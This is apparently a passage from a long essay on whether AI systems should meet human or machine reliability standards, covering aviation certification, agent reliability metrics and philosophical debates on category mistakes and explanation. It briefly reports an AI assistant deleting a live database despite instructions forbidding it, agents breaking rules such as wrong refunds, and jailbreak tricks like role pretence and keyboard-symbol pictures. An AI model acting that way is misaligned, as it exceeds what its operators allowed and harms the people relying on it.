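Suppose engineers want a warning whenever an aircraft close to the ground descends faster than 2,000 feet a minute. They can write that as a requirement, point to the line of code that implements it, and test it at 1,999 and 2,001. They can't do the same for a system that recognises runways in camera images, because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every light and all weather. Instead, they train a neural network on labelled pictures. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training, and no engineer can link a particular weight to a particular requirement.

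The usual check on testing fails too. With conventional code, testers can find instructions that no test has run. But every input to a neural network passes through all its parts to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, so the score no longer measures how thorough the tests were. Engineers also train networks on powerful computers and then move them to small ones on board, where slight differences can appear, much as rounding changed the answers about Feynman.

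A high score on test images isn't enough to certify an AI model either. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must also find out where the model's performance deteriorates, for instance in rare weather or with incomplete sensor data, and show that those limits don't create unacceptable risks.

The main obstacle is untested inputs rather than randomness. The Air Current notes that a learned model can be deterministic on suitable hardware once it has stopped learning, and regulators are starting with such frozen models. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European working group on aviation AI, still describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The makers of a frozen runway detector can't yet show that it gives the right answer for images they never tried, and in that respect it resembles the adding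 program with the hidden bug.

### Where the rules stand

No regulator has finished adapting its rules. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, which sets general requirements for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and the agency had not responded to them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA had promised a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general rules to each branch of aviation. That proposal had not been published by September 2026. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that also covers systems operating with no person present.

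For now, EASA does not accept learned components at levels A or B, and it does not allow them to keep learning in service. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve systems that make decisions people cannot override until 2050.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has stated on its *Technical Discipline* page since at least 2024 that the safety of learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", but it works case by case to learn from real projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, in which Collins Aerospace replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose this function because little could go wrong. It is at level D, and the pilot decides whether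 to follow the advice. The network still had to meet the usual requirements.

The two regulators could eventually accept a common standard, which the American body SAE and the European body EUROCAE are writing under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and supporting papers due in mid-2027. The first edition goes no higher than level C and covers only models trained on labelled examples before going into service.

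Regulators say they set these limits because they have little experience with learned systems and no accepted methods for the higher levels. The limits also fall near the point where testing becomes impractical. By the rule of three, testers need 300,000 failure-free hours to support level C's rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. A thousand simulators could provide those hours in under two weeks, but they would need more than three years for level B and more than three centuries for level A.

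The regulators also disagree about what developers must prove about a learned system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The agency wants developers to state the model's expected error, how confident they are in that figure and how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. SAE and EUROCAE take both views within two lines of one slide, writing that a deployed model "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but also that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Axbom's calculator fits the first description. The second allows for errors, so the question is how many are acceptable, as it is for supporters of the human standard.

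### A program that did what it was designed to do

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS contributed to both crashes. Boeing had designed it to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Given the same readings, it would have done the same thing every time.

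The main fault was in the design. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The rule against single failures applies to catastrophic ones, and Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as less severe because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. After that mistake, developers could link every line of code to a requirement and test it thoroughly without making the aircraft any safer, because the requirement itself was wrong.

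Supporters of the machine standard can reply that Boeing didn't really meet it, because a correct classification would have ruled out the single sensor. They can also point out that the revised program compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event, and that Boeing could install it on every aircraft of the type. Both replies are fair, but they support the whole engineering process, including failure analysis and learning from accidents. They don't support determinism itself, since MCAS was deterministic before the repair too.

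### Work that no conventional machine can do

For much of what AI does, there is no comparable conventional machine. No conventional program can competently summarise a letter of complaint or mark a medical student's case summary. In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention seeing in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. If a helicopter crew looking for casualties in fog is refused an imperfect detector, they have to rely on their own eyes.

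Axbom would rather do without the poems, and some companies are making a similar choice. EASA observed in 2024 that high safety standards were pushing certain applicants towards AI that works from explicit rules and stored knowledge. But doing without a useful detector or marker may do much more harm than doing without a poem, as the argument about waiting showed. Many of these tasks, unlike a sum, also have no single right answer, so someone would first have to define "right all the time".

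A more useful version of the machine standard depends on how people use an output. EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal approval if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs a level of approval that matches the risk. Suppose an accountant asks a language model to write a spreadsheet formula. Once the accountant has checked the formula, the spreadsheet can apply it to 10,000 invoices with the reliability that Axbom wants. If the model worked out the 10,000 totals itself, the accountant would have to check every one.

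Engineers can also have a conventional program monitor a learned one and take over if the learned program leaves a set of safe limits, so most of the proof of safety can concern the simpler program. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) includes this method, called run-time assurance, among those it assesses. The method works only if somebody can write the limits down. A program can easily check whether two aircraft are too close together, but not whether a summary has left out the one sentence that mattered. For work like summarizing, supporters of the machine standard have to choose between having people check every output and not using the system.

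## The case for a separate standard

People could check AI's work much faster if they knew where to expect its mistakes. They often know this about human work, and many everyday checks rely on it. Supporters of a separate standard argue that AI makes mistakes in other places that those checks don't cover. Certifying AI like flight software doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can write down the right response to every request in advance. Supporters therefore want requirements based on the ways AI fails.

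### Mistakes in unexpected places

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), security expert Schneier and data scientist Sanders argue that AI's mistakes stand out for their weirdness rather than their number or severity. They start from the precautions people already take against human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These precautions work because people know roughly which mistakes to expect.

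Human errors tend to come at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and is also likely to answer some with "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders write that a language model may be as likely to make a mistake in calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and that it sounds equally confident either way.

Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 questions, ten on each of ten subjects, and each get ten wrong. All the person's errors are in calculus, while the model gets one question wrong in every subject. A checker looks at one answer per subject. The person's calculus answer is wrong, so the checker goes through the other nine calculus answers and finds all ten errors in 19 checks. With the model, the first ten checks find one error on average, and about a third of the time they find none. Finding the error in history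 doesn't help the checker find the one in geography.

Real errors, by both people and AI, are less tidy than this. Brady's radiologists mostly didn't know they had missed something, and Schneier and Sanders list ways in which models resemble people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes the results of opinion polls. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, but others don't. One group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling them out in pictures made of keyboard symbols. Schneier and Sanders's essay offers examples rather than measurements and describes the models of early 2025, so experiments are needed to determine how odd AI's errors are.

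One of the two remedies Schneier and Sanders propose is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily, so that the usual checks catch more errors. But a model with only human-like errors might be harder to correct, unless its errors also clustered or came with signs of doubt, because a slightly wrong tax rate is harder to notice than a claim that cabbages eat goats.

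The other remedy is to invent checks that suit AI. An operator can ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, whereas a human colleague would not tolerate this repetition for long. This exposes errors that depend on chance or wording, but not errors the model makes consistently. Asking a model to check its own work also helps somewhat, though the model may produce a plausible-sounding but absurd justification for a mistake. Schneier and Sanders would meanwhile confine AI to decisions that suit its actual abilities.

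The problem changes when AI takes actions as well as answering questions. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is asked for coffee and buys a coffee plantation, or orders a cup for delivery in three weeks. A friend might bring the wrong kind of coffee, but few employers have a rule against buying plantations because their human employees have never needed one.

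### Higher standards of truth

Some supporters of a separate standard also want it to be stricter than the one for people. Before chatbots were in wide use, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued in *Truthful AI* (2021) for holding AI to a stricter standard on false statements, and gave two reasons.

The first argument for a separate standard is that the usual ways of holding people to account don't work for AI. The law often punishes a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive, and it is unclear how that test applies to a language model. A model also can't be held personally liable, as an employee who lies for a company may be. Yet a single system can give false information to millions of people.

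The second reason is that strict rules are less burdensome when they apply to AI. Punishing people harshly for every false statement would be oppressive, but few people would defend a machine's right to lie. Monitoring is also easier, because software can check a model's statements in bulk. Evans and colleagues also thought it plausible that AI could consistently meet a higher standard than people can.

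They considered three possible rules:

- AI must not cause damage by saying false things. Enforcing this would mean tracing the effects of each statement, which is slow and expensive, and some victims never find out that anyone misled them.
- AI must say only what it believes. Someone would first have to establish what a model believes, and developers might end up with models that sincerely believe whatever is convenient.
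- AI must say only what is true. Evans and colleagues prefer this one, but since perfect truthfulness is impossible, they would settle for a ban on "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as "unacceptably likely to be false".

The last rule would become stricter as AI improved. GPT-5's miscount of the b's in "blueberry" was negligent if comparable models in August 2025 could reliably count them, but not if none of them could. Anyone applying the rule also has to measure how many useful answers a model withholds, because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never says anything false.

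### What to measure

Rabanser and colleagues explain why AI agents can't yet be judged by failures per hour, as machines are, although that would be the simplest standard. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, so they need to know what counts as a failure, what people will ask of the system and what conditions it will meet.

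For an agent, all three are unclear. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The customer is happy, but the agent would also have changed the booking for a thief who had guessed the reference. Users can also ask for almost anything, and the websites and databases that an agent relies on keep changing. A rate of one failure per thousand hours therefore means little unless we know which requests the agent handled in those hours.

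Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's behaviour with twelve metrics in four groups, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They present the metrics as a starting point, noting that software engineers also counted defects long before their field had a theory of reliability.

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same |
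| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does |

The robustness metrics are simple ratios. For rephrased requests, the score is

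accuracy with rephrased requests / accuracy with the original requests,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. One that gets 20% right both times scores 1, so the metric separates robustness from skill.

Predictability needs more than one number. Suppose two agents each complete seven tasks out of ten. Agent A says it is 70% confident every time. Agent B says 95% after each success and 30% after each failure. A's confidence matches its average perfectly, so it scores 1 for calibration, while B scores only about 0.88. But B is far more useful, because its user knows which three tasks to redo. The Brier score captures this:

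1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A scores 0.79 and B 0.97.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity),

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that makes a minor slip on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that does something disastrous on 1% of them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is itself an average, though, so anyone who uses it should also look at the worst cases separately.

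### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues first published their study in February 2026 and updated it for a conference in July. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents did 165 general tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The general tasks involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

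Besides repeating every task, the researchers had a model rewrite each request five times, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of dates and data, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Another model, GPT-4o, read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but reliability rose only slightly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability. An agent that completed 27.6% of its tasks scored 0.76 for reliability, while one that completed 52.8% scored 0.73.

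Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.87 if it succeeded four times out of five on a fifth of its tasks and got the same result every time on each of the others. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a user rephrased the request. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

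GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the general tasks and only slightly more reliable on the customer-service tasks. Stronger models have come out since, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so these figures describe the first half of 2026.

The gap between accuracy and reliability also depends partly on how the researchers built the scores. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and all 15 agents already scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, so it had little room to rise. The evidence of slow progress is stronger for consistency and for the agents' ability to tell successes from failures.

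Other benchmarks now measure how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at a task. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* collects such figures from mid-2026. In a test of customer support for a bank, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of the tasks on a single attempt and about 21% on all four attempts. If it had had the same 37% chance of success on every task, it would have completed fewer than 2% of them on all four attempts. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and a bank could try to identify the tasks it handles reliably.

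In a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro completed 78% of tasks correctly on a single attempt and 29% correctly on all five attempts. Since 0.78⁵ is about 0.29, either almost every task was equally likely to go wrong, or the benchmark's makers calculated the second figure from the first instead of measuring it. If the tasks were equally risky, a tax firm would have no safe subset of them to give the model.

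### Generality, high stakes and automation

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and one of Rabanser's co-authors, draws a practical conclusion from such results. In a keynote in Seoul on 9 July 2026, published in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that for the time being an agent can have only two of three properties. It can be general-purpose, meaning that a user can instruct it to do many different tasks. It can do high-stakes work. And it can be automated, with nobody supervising. Each pair already has examples:

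- General-purpose and high-stakes: a programmer has an agent write code for a payment system, and reviews it before release.
- General-purpose and automated: an agent searches the web by itself and writes a report. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan finds such research tools more useful than shopping agents, since they take no costly actions in the real world.
- High-stakes and automated: an autopilot or a driverless taxi does one job that its makers designed it for.

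The reasoning is that general-purpose agents are still unreliable, so leaving them alone with high-stakes work is too risky. In a reply to a reader on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called this an empirical claim and said he had seen no convincing counterexample since it was first posted a year earlier. Substantial progress on reliability could overturn it, as could a non-technical development such as insurance for AI. Insurance would compensate victims of errors but wouldn't by itself make errors rarer.

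The reader had complained that Narayanan didn't properly define "high-stakes" or "automated". Without clear definitions, a defender of the claim could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the stakes were low or that somebody was supervising. The lack of examples could reflect caution among companies and regulators as well as the agents' limits. Still, the claim is a useful warning to companies that take an agent that works well under supervision and remove the supervisor. In 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

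In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that an unsupervised agent would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate for high-stakes work. Above that, they think, the unpredictability of the remaining errors would no longer matter. At that accuracy, an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day would make between one error a day and one every hundred days. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They concede that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

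Their own tests are much too small to show whether an agent is that reliable. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 tasks without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% takes 300,000. An agent that completed all 26 airline tasks would have shown only that it probably fails on fewer than about 11% of such tasks.

### Who sets the pass mark

Critics can object that whoever writes a separate standard can make it as easy or as hard as they like. A hospital that applies the human standard can compare a system with its nurses, and aviation regulators took their one-in-a-billion limit from an accident record. A reliability score of 0.87 has no such reference point. Rabanser and colleagues didn't give people the same tests, so their results don't show whether a good clerk would score 0.80 or 0.99.

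The choice of metrics can also change which agent ranks first. Princeton's tracker gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness, and its top agent leads the runner-up by 0.87 to 0.86. Without predictability, the runner-up would lead by about 0.90 to 0.88. There can be good reasons to change the weights. Consistency is a drawback in a brainstorming tool, for example. But a company that chose the weights after seeing its own results could easily pick ones that favored its product.

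Even careful researchers with nothing to sell make mistakes in these measurements. In the first version of the study, the formula for consistency gave a task completed correctly four times out of five a score of 0, when it should have been 0.36. Agents could also sometimes find the answers to the general tasks in a file or on the web. Outside readers spotted the faulty formula because the researchers had published it, and the researchers found and closed the leaks themselves when they audited their software. A company that grades its own product in private has less reason to look for such errors.

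The truthfulness rule has a similar weakness. It compares each model with other AI systems of its time, so if the whole industry misses the same problem, no developer counts as negligent. Evans and colleagues worry more about governments or political groups capturing the bodies that decide what is true and using them for censorship or propaganda. They would therefore limit the rules to egregious falsehoods and leave AI free to put forward unconventional views.

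Some precautions make a self-serving standard less likely. Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so the results couldn't influence the selection. Another precaution is to have an outside body write the standard, and researchers at Princeton University have offered their framework to NIST, the American standards institute.

But even an independent body has to decide how many failures are acceptable, and it can't get that number by studying AI's own failures. It has to use something else, such as the record of the people who do the job now or the harm that existing safety rules allow. Suppose a bank's staff send one payment in 2,000 to the wrong account. The bank could require an agent to do no worse, and showing that would take about 6,000 test payments without an error. It could then add requirements that it would never think of imposing on a clerk, such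 as making the same payment correctly when the customer asks for it in twenty different ways.

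## Whether the comparisons rest on a category mistake

A bank that bases its AI agent's error limit on its clerks' record assumes that it makes sense to compare the two. Some people on each side of the debate think the other side's comparison is a category mistake, meaning that it treats AI as a kind of thing it isn't. If they were right, measuring error rates more carefully wouldn't fix the comparison.

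### The visitor who couldn't find the university

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) introduced the idea of a category mistake with the example of a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor is looking for another building, but the university is the way everything they have already seen is organised.

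Ryle defined a concept's category as the set of logically legitimate ways to use the concept. Someone makes a category mistake by treating a thing from one category as if it belonged to another. Ryle criticized Descartes's picture of the mind as an invisible second thing that runs the body, which he mocked as "the Ghost in the Machine".

The book's first chapter, *Descartes' myth*, also suggests a test, which is whether we can join two terms with "and", as we can when they belong to the same category. A shopper can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. By this test, comparing error counts seems to involve no category mistake. "The clerk and the agent each sent one payment to the wrong account" is an ordinary sentence that anyone with the bank's records can check, while "The clerk and the agent are both ashamed" is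 much odder.

Philosophers don't agree on what a category mistake is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* offers no definition and starts from examples such as "The number two is blue". Dictionaries typically define a category mistake as giving a thing a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", then "Two is odd" would be a category mistake, since only odd numbers are odd, but it is just false. In the 1940s and 1950s most philosophers agreed with Ryle that category mistakes are meaningless. Willard Quine called that view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". It is also unclear how Ryle's main case, the mind and the body, relates to simple ones like the blue number. So anyone who accuses an opponent of a category mistake still has to explain what is wrong with the opponent's claim.

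### Both sides make the accusation

Emberton doesn't use Ryle's term, but in advising people to stop thinking of AI as software, he or she implies that critics make a category mistake by expecting AI to behave as software does. Emberton adds that people share perhaps 60% of their DNA with bananas, yet nobody would understand their friends better by thinking of them as fruit. Similarly, we may learn little about how a language model behaves from knowing that it runs on a computer.

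Axbom makes the opposite complaint. AI isn't sentient, so it isn't really "making mistakes". It operates according to its programming, which is entirely human-made even when the output depends on probabilities. On this view, anyone who excuses its errors as human has mistaken a tool for a person. (Axbom is only partly right about the programming, since nobody writes a model's weights by hand.)

The data scientist von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, calls the word "hallucination" a "category error". A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. A language model has no senses that could deceive it, so when it invents a fact it is just wrong. Von Csefalvay also argues that the model isn't wrong on its own terms, because its developers trained it to produce probable text and it did. But the same reasoning would imply that Boeing's MCAS made no error when it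 pushed the nose down, since it too did what it was designed to do. Whether an output is an error depends on what people are using it for.

### Is it bullshit?

Three philosophers, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, proposed a different word in a 2024 paper that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* discusses. They took it from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts, or what they believe about them. A bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true or false. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, which the three philosophers wrote for a wider audience, gives the argument:

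1. Bullshitters are people who don't care whether what they say is true.
2. A language model predicts what text should come next, and nothing in that process checks the text against the world.
3. The model therefore cannot care about truth, and all its output is bullshit, even when it is true.

They contrast this with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyesight normally works, but here it fails. They argue that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world. They also worry that words like "hallucination" shift blame from programmers and users to the program. In 2023 a lawyer got into trouble for using ChatGPT to research a legal brief that cited some nonexistent cases. If people say that ChatGPT hallucinated the cases, they may forget that the lawyer should have looked them up.

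The worry about blame is reasonable, but the argument has weaknesses. The second step is out of date, because developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding answers that a computer verifies as correct. The third step treats being unable to care as being indifferent. A thermometer can't care about the temperature, but nobody calls its readings bullshit. According to the passage that Language Log quotes, Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters necessarily try to deceive others about what they are up to. Trying to deceive is something people do, so "bullshit" brings back the comparison with people that it was supposed to remove. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer this, because they allow for a "soft" kind of bullshit that involves no intention to deceive.

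Even if the word "bullshit" fits, it doesn't help anyone decide how many errors to accept. A system that is wrong once in ten answers and one that is wrong once in a million would both be bullshit machines, but users would prefer the second.

### The premise that both sides need

Written out as arguments, the two accusations look like this:

| | Emberton | Axbom |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Closer to a person than to conventional software | A tool |
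| What people expect of such things | Some mistakes | The right answer every time |
| Conclusion | It is unreasonable to demand exactness | It is unreasonable to excuse errors as human |

Both arguments also need the premise that what a thing is determines how well it has to perform. Without it, even if Axbom is right that AI is a tool, nothing follows about how often it may be wrong. People use many inexact tools, such as metal detectors that give false alarms. Emberton could also be right that AI resembles a person, and we still might not accept its errors. Hospitals, for example, do not accept that surgeons will sometimes operate on the wrong leg.

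The premise also does badly in cases where different kinds of things do the same job.

- **A guide dog.** Trainers won't pass a dog that leads its owner in front of cars, and they wouldn't accept "it's only a dog" as an excuse. They set the standard by what a blind person needs in traffic. Most dogs would fail it.
- **A contractor.** If a factory hires an outside electrician instead of using its own, the legal relationship changes, but an inspector tests the wiring in the same way. The same test would make sense if a robot had done the work.
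- **A lift.** Many lifts used to have an operator, who had to stop level with the floor and keep the gates shut while the lift was moving. When automatic controls replaced the operators, passengers still needed both. Engineers could also demand more, because a device that stops the lift from moving with its doors open is cheap and doesn't get distracted. But they would have had the same reason to fit one in a lift with an operator.

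In all three cases the standard depends on the job, the harm a failure would do and what people can achieve at a reasonable cost. What a thing is still matters as evidence of how it is likely to fail. A guide dog may chase a cat and an electrician won't, so it makes sense to test only the dog around cats. Supporters of a separate standard can defend extra tests for AI in the same way, without claiming that AI is a category of its own.

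### Performance and blame

For other purposes, what a thing is matters directly. When a clerk sends a payment to the wrong account, the manager can ask for an explanation and tell the clerk off. The clerk can apologise and promise to check account numbers in future. Ryle counts criticism, teaching and punishment among the ways people deliberately influence one another's minds. These methods work because the clerk understands the criticism, cares about it and remembers it the next day.

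An AI agent can produce the words of an apology, but people value an apology because it comes from someone who accepts responsibility and means to act differently. A promise is also worth little unless somebody will be there to keep it. A customer's complaint doesn't by itself change the model's weights, so the next customer deals with the same model. Its developer can retrain it, but that is more like adjusting a scale than telling off a clerk. This is true of current systems but might not be true of every future machine.

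A standard for performance, which sets how often and how badly something may go wrong, is different from a standard for blame, which concerns whether somebody did less than others could reasonably expect of them. Even a person can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a nurse at the end of a double shift has to choose between two drugs in nearly identical boxes and picks the wrong one. Colleagues may not blame the nurse at all, but the hospital still counts the error and changes the boxes.

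"People make mistakes too" can therefore be a comparison of performance or an excuse. We can check the comparison by counting mistakes. Someone who offers it as an excuse is asking us to forgive an AI system that nobody could sensibly blame, which is the closest the debate comes to a real category mistake. Axbom's objection works only against the excuse.

Von Csefalvay sees a similar danger in medical language. Criminal law excuses some people whose mental illness prevented them from knowing what they were doing. If we describe a model's errors as symptoms, we may be tempted to excuse them too, although there is no patient. The word "wrong" doesn't have this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that Ryle thought most words have somewhat different but related meanings in different contexts. A clock and a witness can both be wrong, though only the witness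 can be dishonest. We can therefore call an AI's answer wrong without implying that the AI is capable of dishonesty.

### Poor analogies

Most of the other comparisons are analogies, and an analogy can be poor without being a category mistake. Ryle's visitor could not have corrected his mistake by looking around Oxford for longer, but someone who compares a language model with a calculator can use tests to find where the comparison fails. The analogy may be good when the model adds up invoices and poor when it marks essays. Emberton's rough comparison of AI with people is plainly an analogy too.

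"Hallucination" can also be just a poor metaphor, as the three philosophers in Scientific American describe it. People who use the word only to mean a fluent false answer aren't claiming that the model has senses, just as people who talk about a computer virus aren't claiming that the computer has a biological infection.

Whether a sentence sounds like a category mistake can depend on what the listener already believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men, and normal to people who know that some are women. "The model believes that Paris is in France" may be similar. It sounds like nonsense to von Csefalvay, who holds that models have no beliefs, but calling it nonsense doesn't show that they have none.

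### The dispute over explanations

Philosophers have argued in more detail about the related question of whether algorithms should have to explain their decisions better than people do. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks for some purposes.

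Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, called this a double standard. Their argument has three steps:

1. People can't fully explain their decisions either. They are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer, for example, may be swayed by how well an applicant is dressed. Even judges' reasons can hide what really moved them, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness is credible.
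2. We accept people's decisions anyway if they give sensible reasons in ordinary terms.
3. How much explanation we demand should depend on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes the decision. So an algorithm that gives reasons of the same sort has done enough.

Zerilli and colleagues describe those reasons using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday to save money for a house, describing her neurons wouldn't help her friends understand why. Similarly, a car insurer doesn't have to reveal its algorithm's inner workings. It could tell a customer that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night.

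Zerilli and colleagues allow one exception. If AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a stricter standard for AI "would probably be justified", since there would be little reason to use it if it were no better. They also discuss the objection that people who make mistakes risk dismissal or prison, while algorithms don't. They reply that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, and a machine has no such motives. This reply works well for corruption but less well for carelessness, because the threat of dismissal also makes people check their work. Such threats can't make an algorithm more careful, though they can make its developer more careful.

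Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with two arguments. The first uses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could be said to have "believed" that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards and "decided" to push the nose down. This explanation in terms of beliefs and desires leaves out what engineers most needed to know, which is that one faulty sensor was enough to produce the belief. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design, but not a pilot's brain. The second argument is that people are more responsible for algorithms because they have more control over them, and so should demand more of them by default. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that other considerations can override this default, for instance if it would keep a powerful but opaque system from being useful.

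Their other argument is that beliefs and desires can't explain some neural networks at all. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures and relies on a quantity such as

*x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅,

where each *x* is the colour value of one pixel. No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this number. Another program could offer an approximate translation, but nobody could check that it was faithful. The only explanation left is a technical one, which we don't ask of people.

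The two arguments don't fit together very well. Engineers could repair MCAS because people had designed it line by line. The dog detector's formula came out of training, so its developers have much less control over it and therefore less of the responsibility that the Boeing argument relies on. They are still responsible for deciding to use it.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that we should therefore trust it equally. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so we know roughly what they lead to. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI may invent new ways that are harder to find. If new kinds of humans appeared who were as varied as AI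 and changed as fast, Hill thinks we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either. Because the same test applies to humans and AI, Hill sees no double standard in demanding more transparency from AI.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, questions whether people are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues suggest. People can certainly be wrong about their own reasons. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture. Most didn't notice, and sincerely explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. But Peters points out that giving a reason often changes what people do afterwards. A manager who says an applicant lacked experience will feel some pressure to apply the same rule to the next applicant, so the reason becomes a better guide to the manager's decisions than it was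 at first. In the AI explanation systems Peters discusses, a separate program interprets the network's decisions, and its explanations don't change how the network makes later ones. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI, and leaves open which of the two is more accurate overall.

The contrast is less sharp for language models, because they compute new text from what they have already written. A reason a model gives early in a conversation can influence its later answers to the same user, but not its answers to the next user.

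### What carries over to errors

Zerilli and colleagues' principle that standards should depend on the stakes applies easily to errors, since a misdirected payment costs the customer the same whether a clerk or an agent sent it. Their exception applies too, so if an agent could be far more accurate than clerks at little extra cost, the bank should insist on it, as engineers did with the lift doors.

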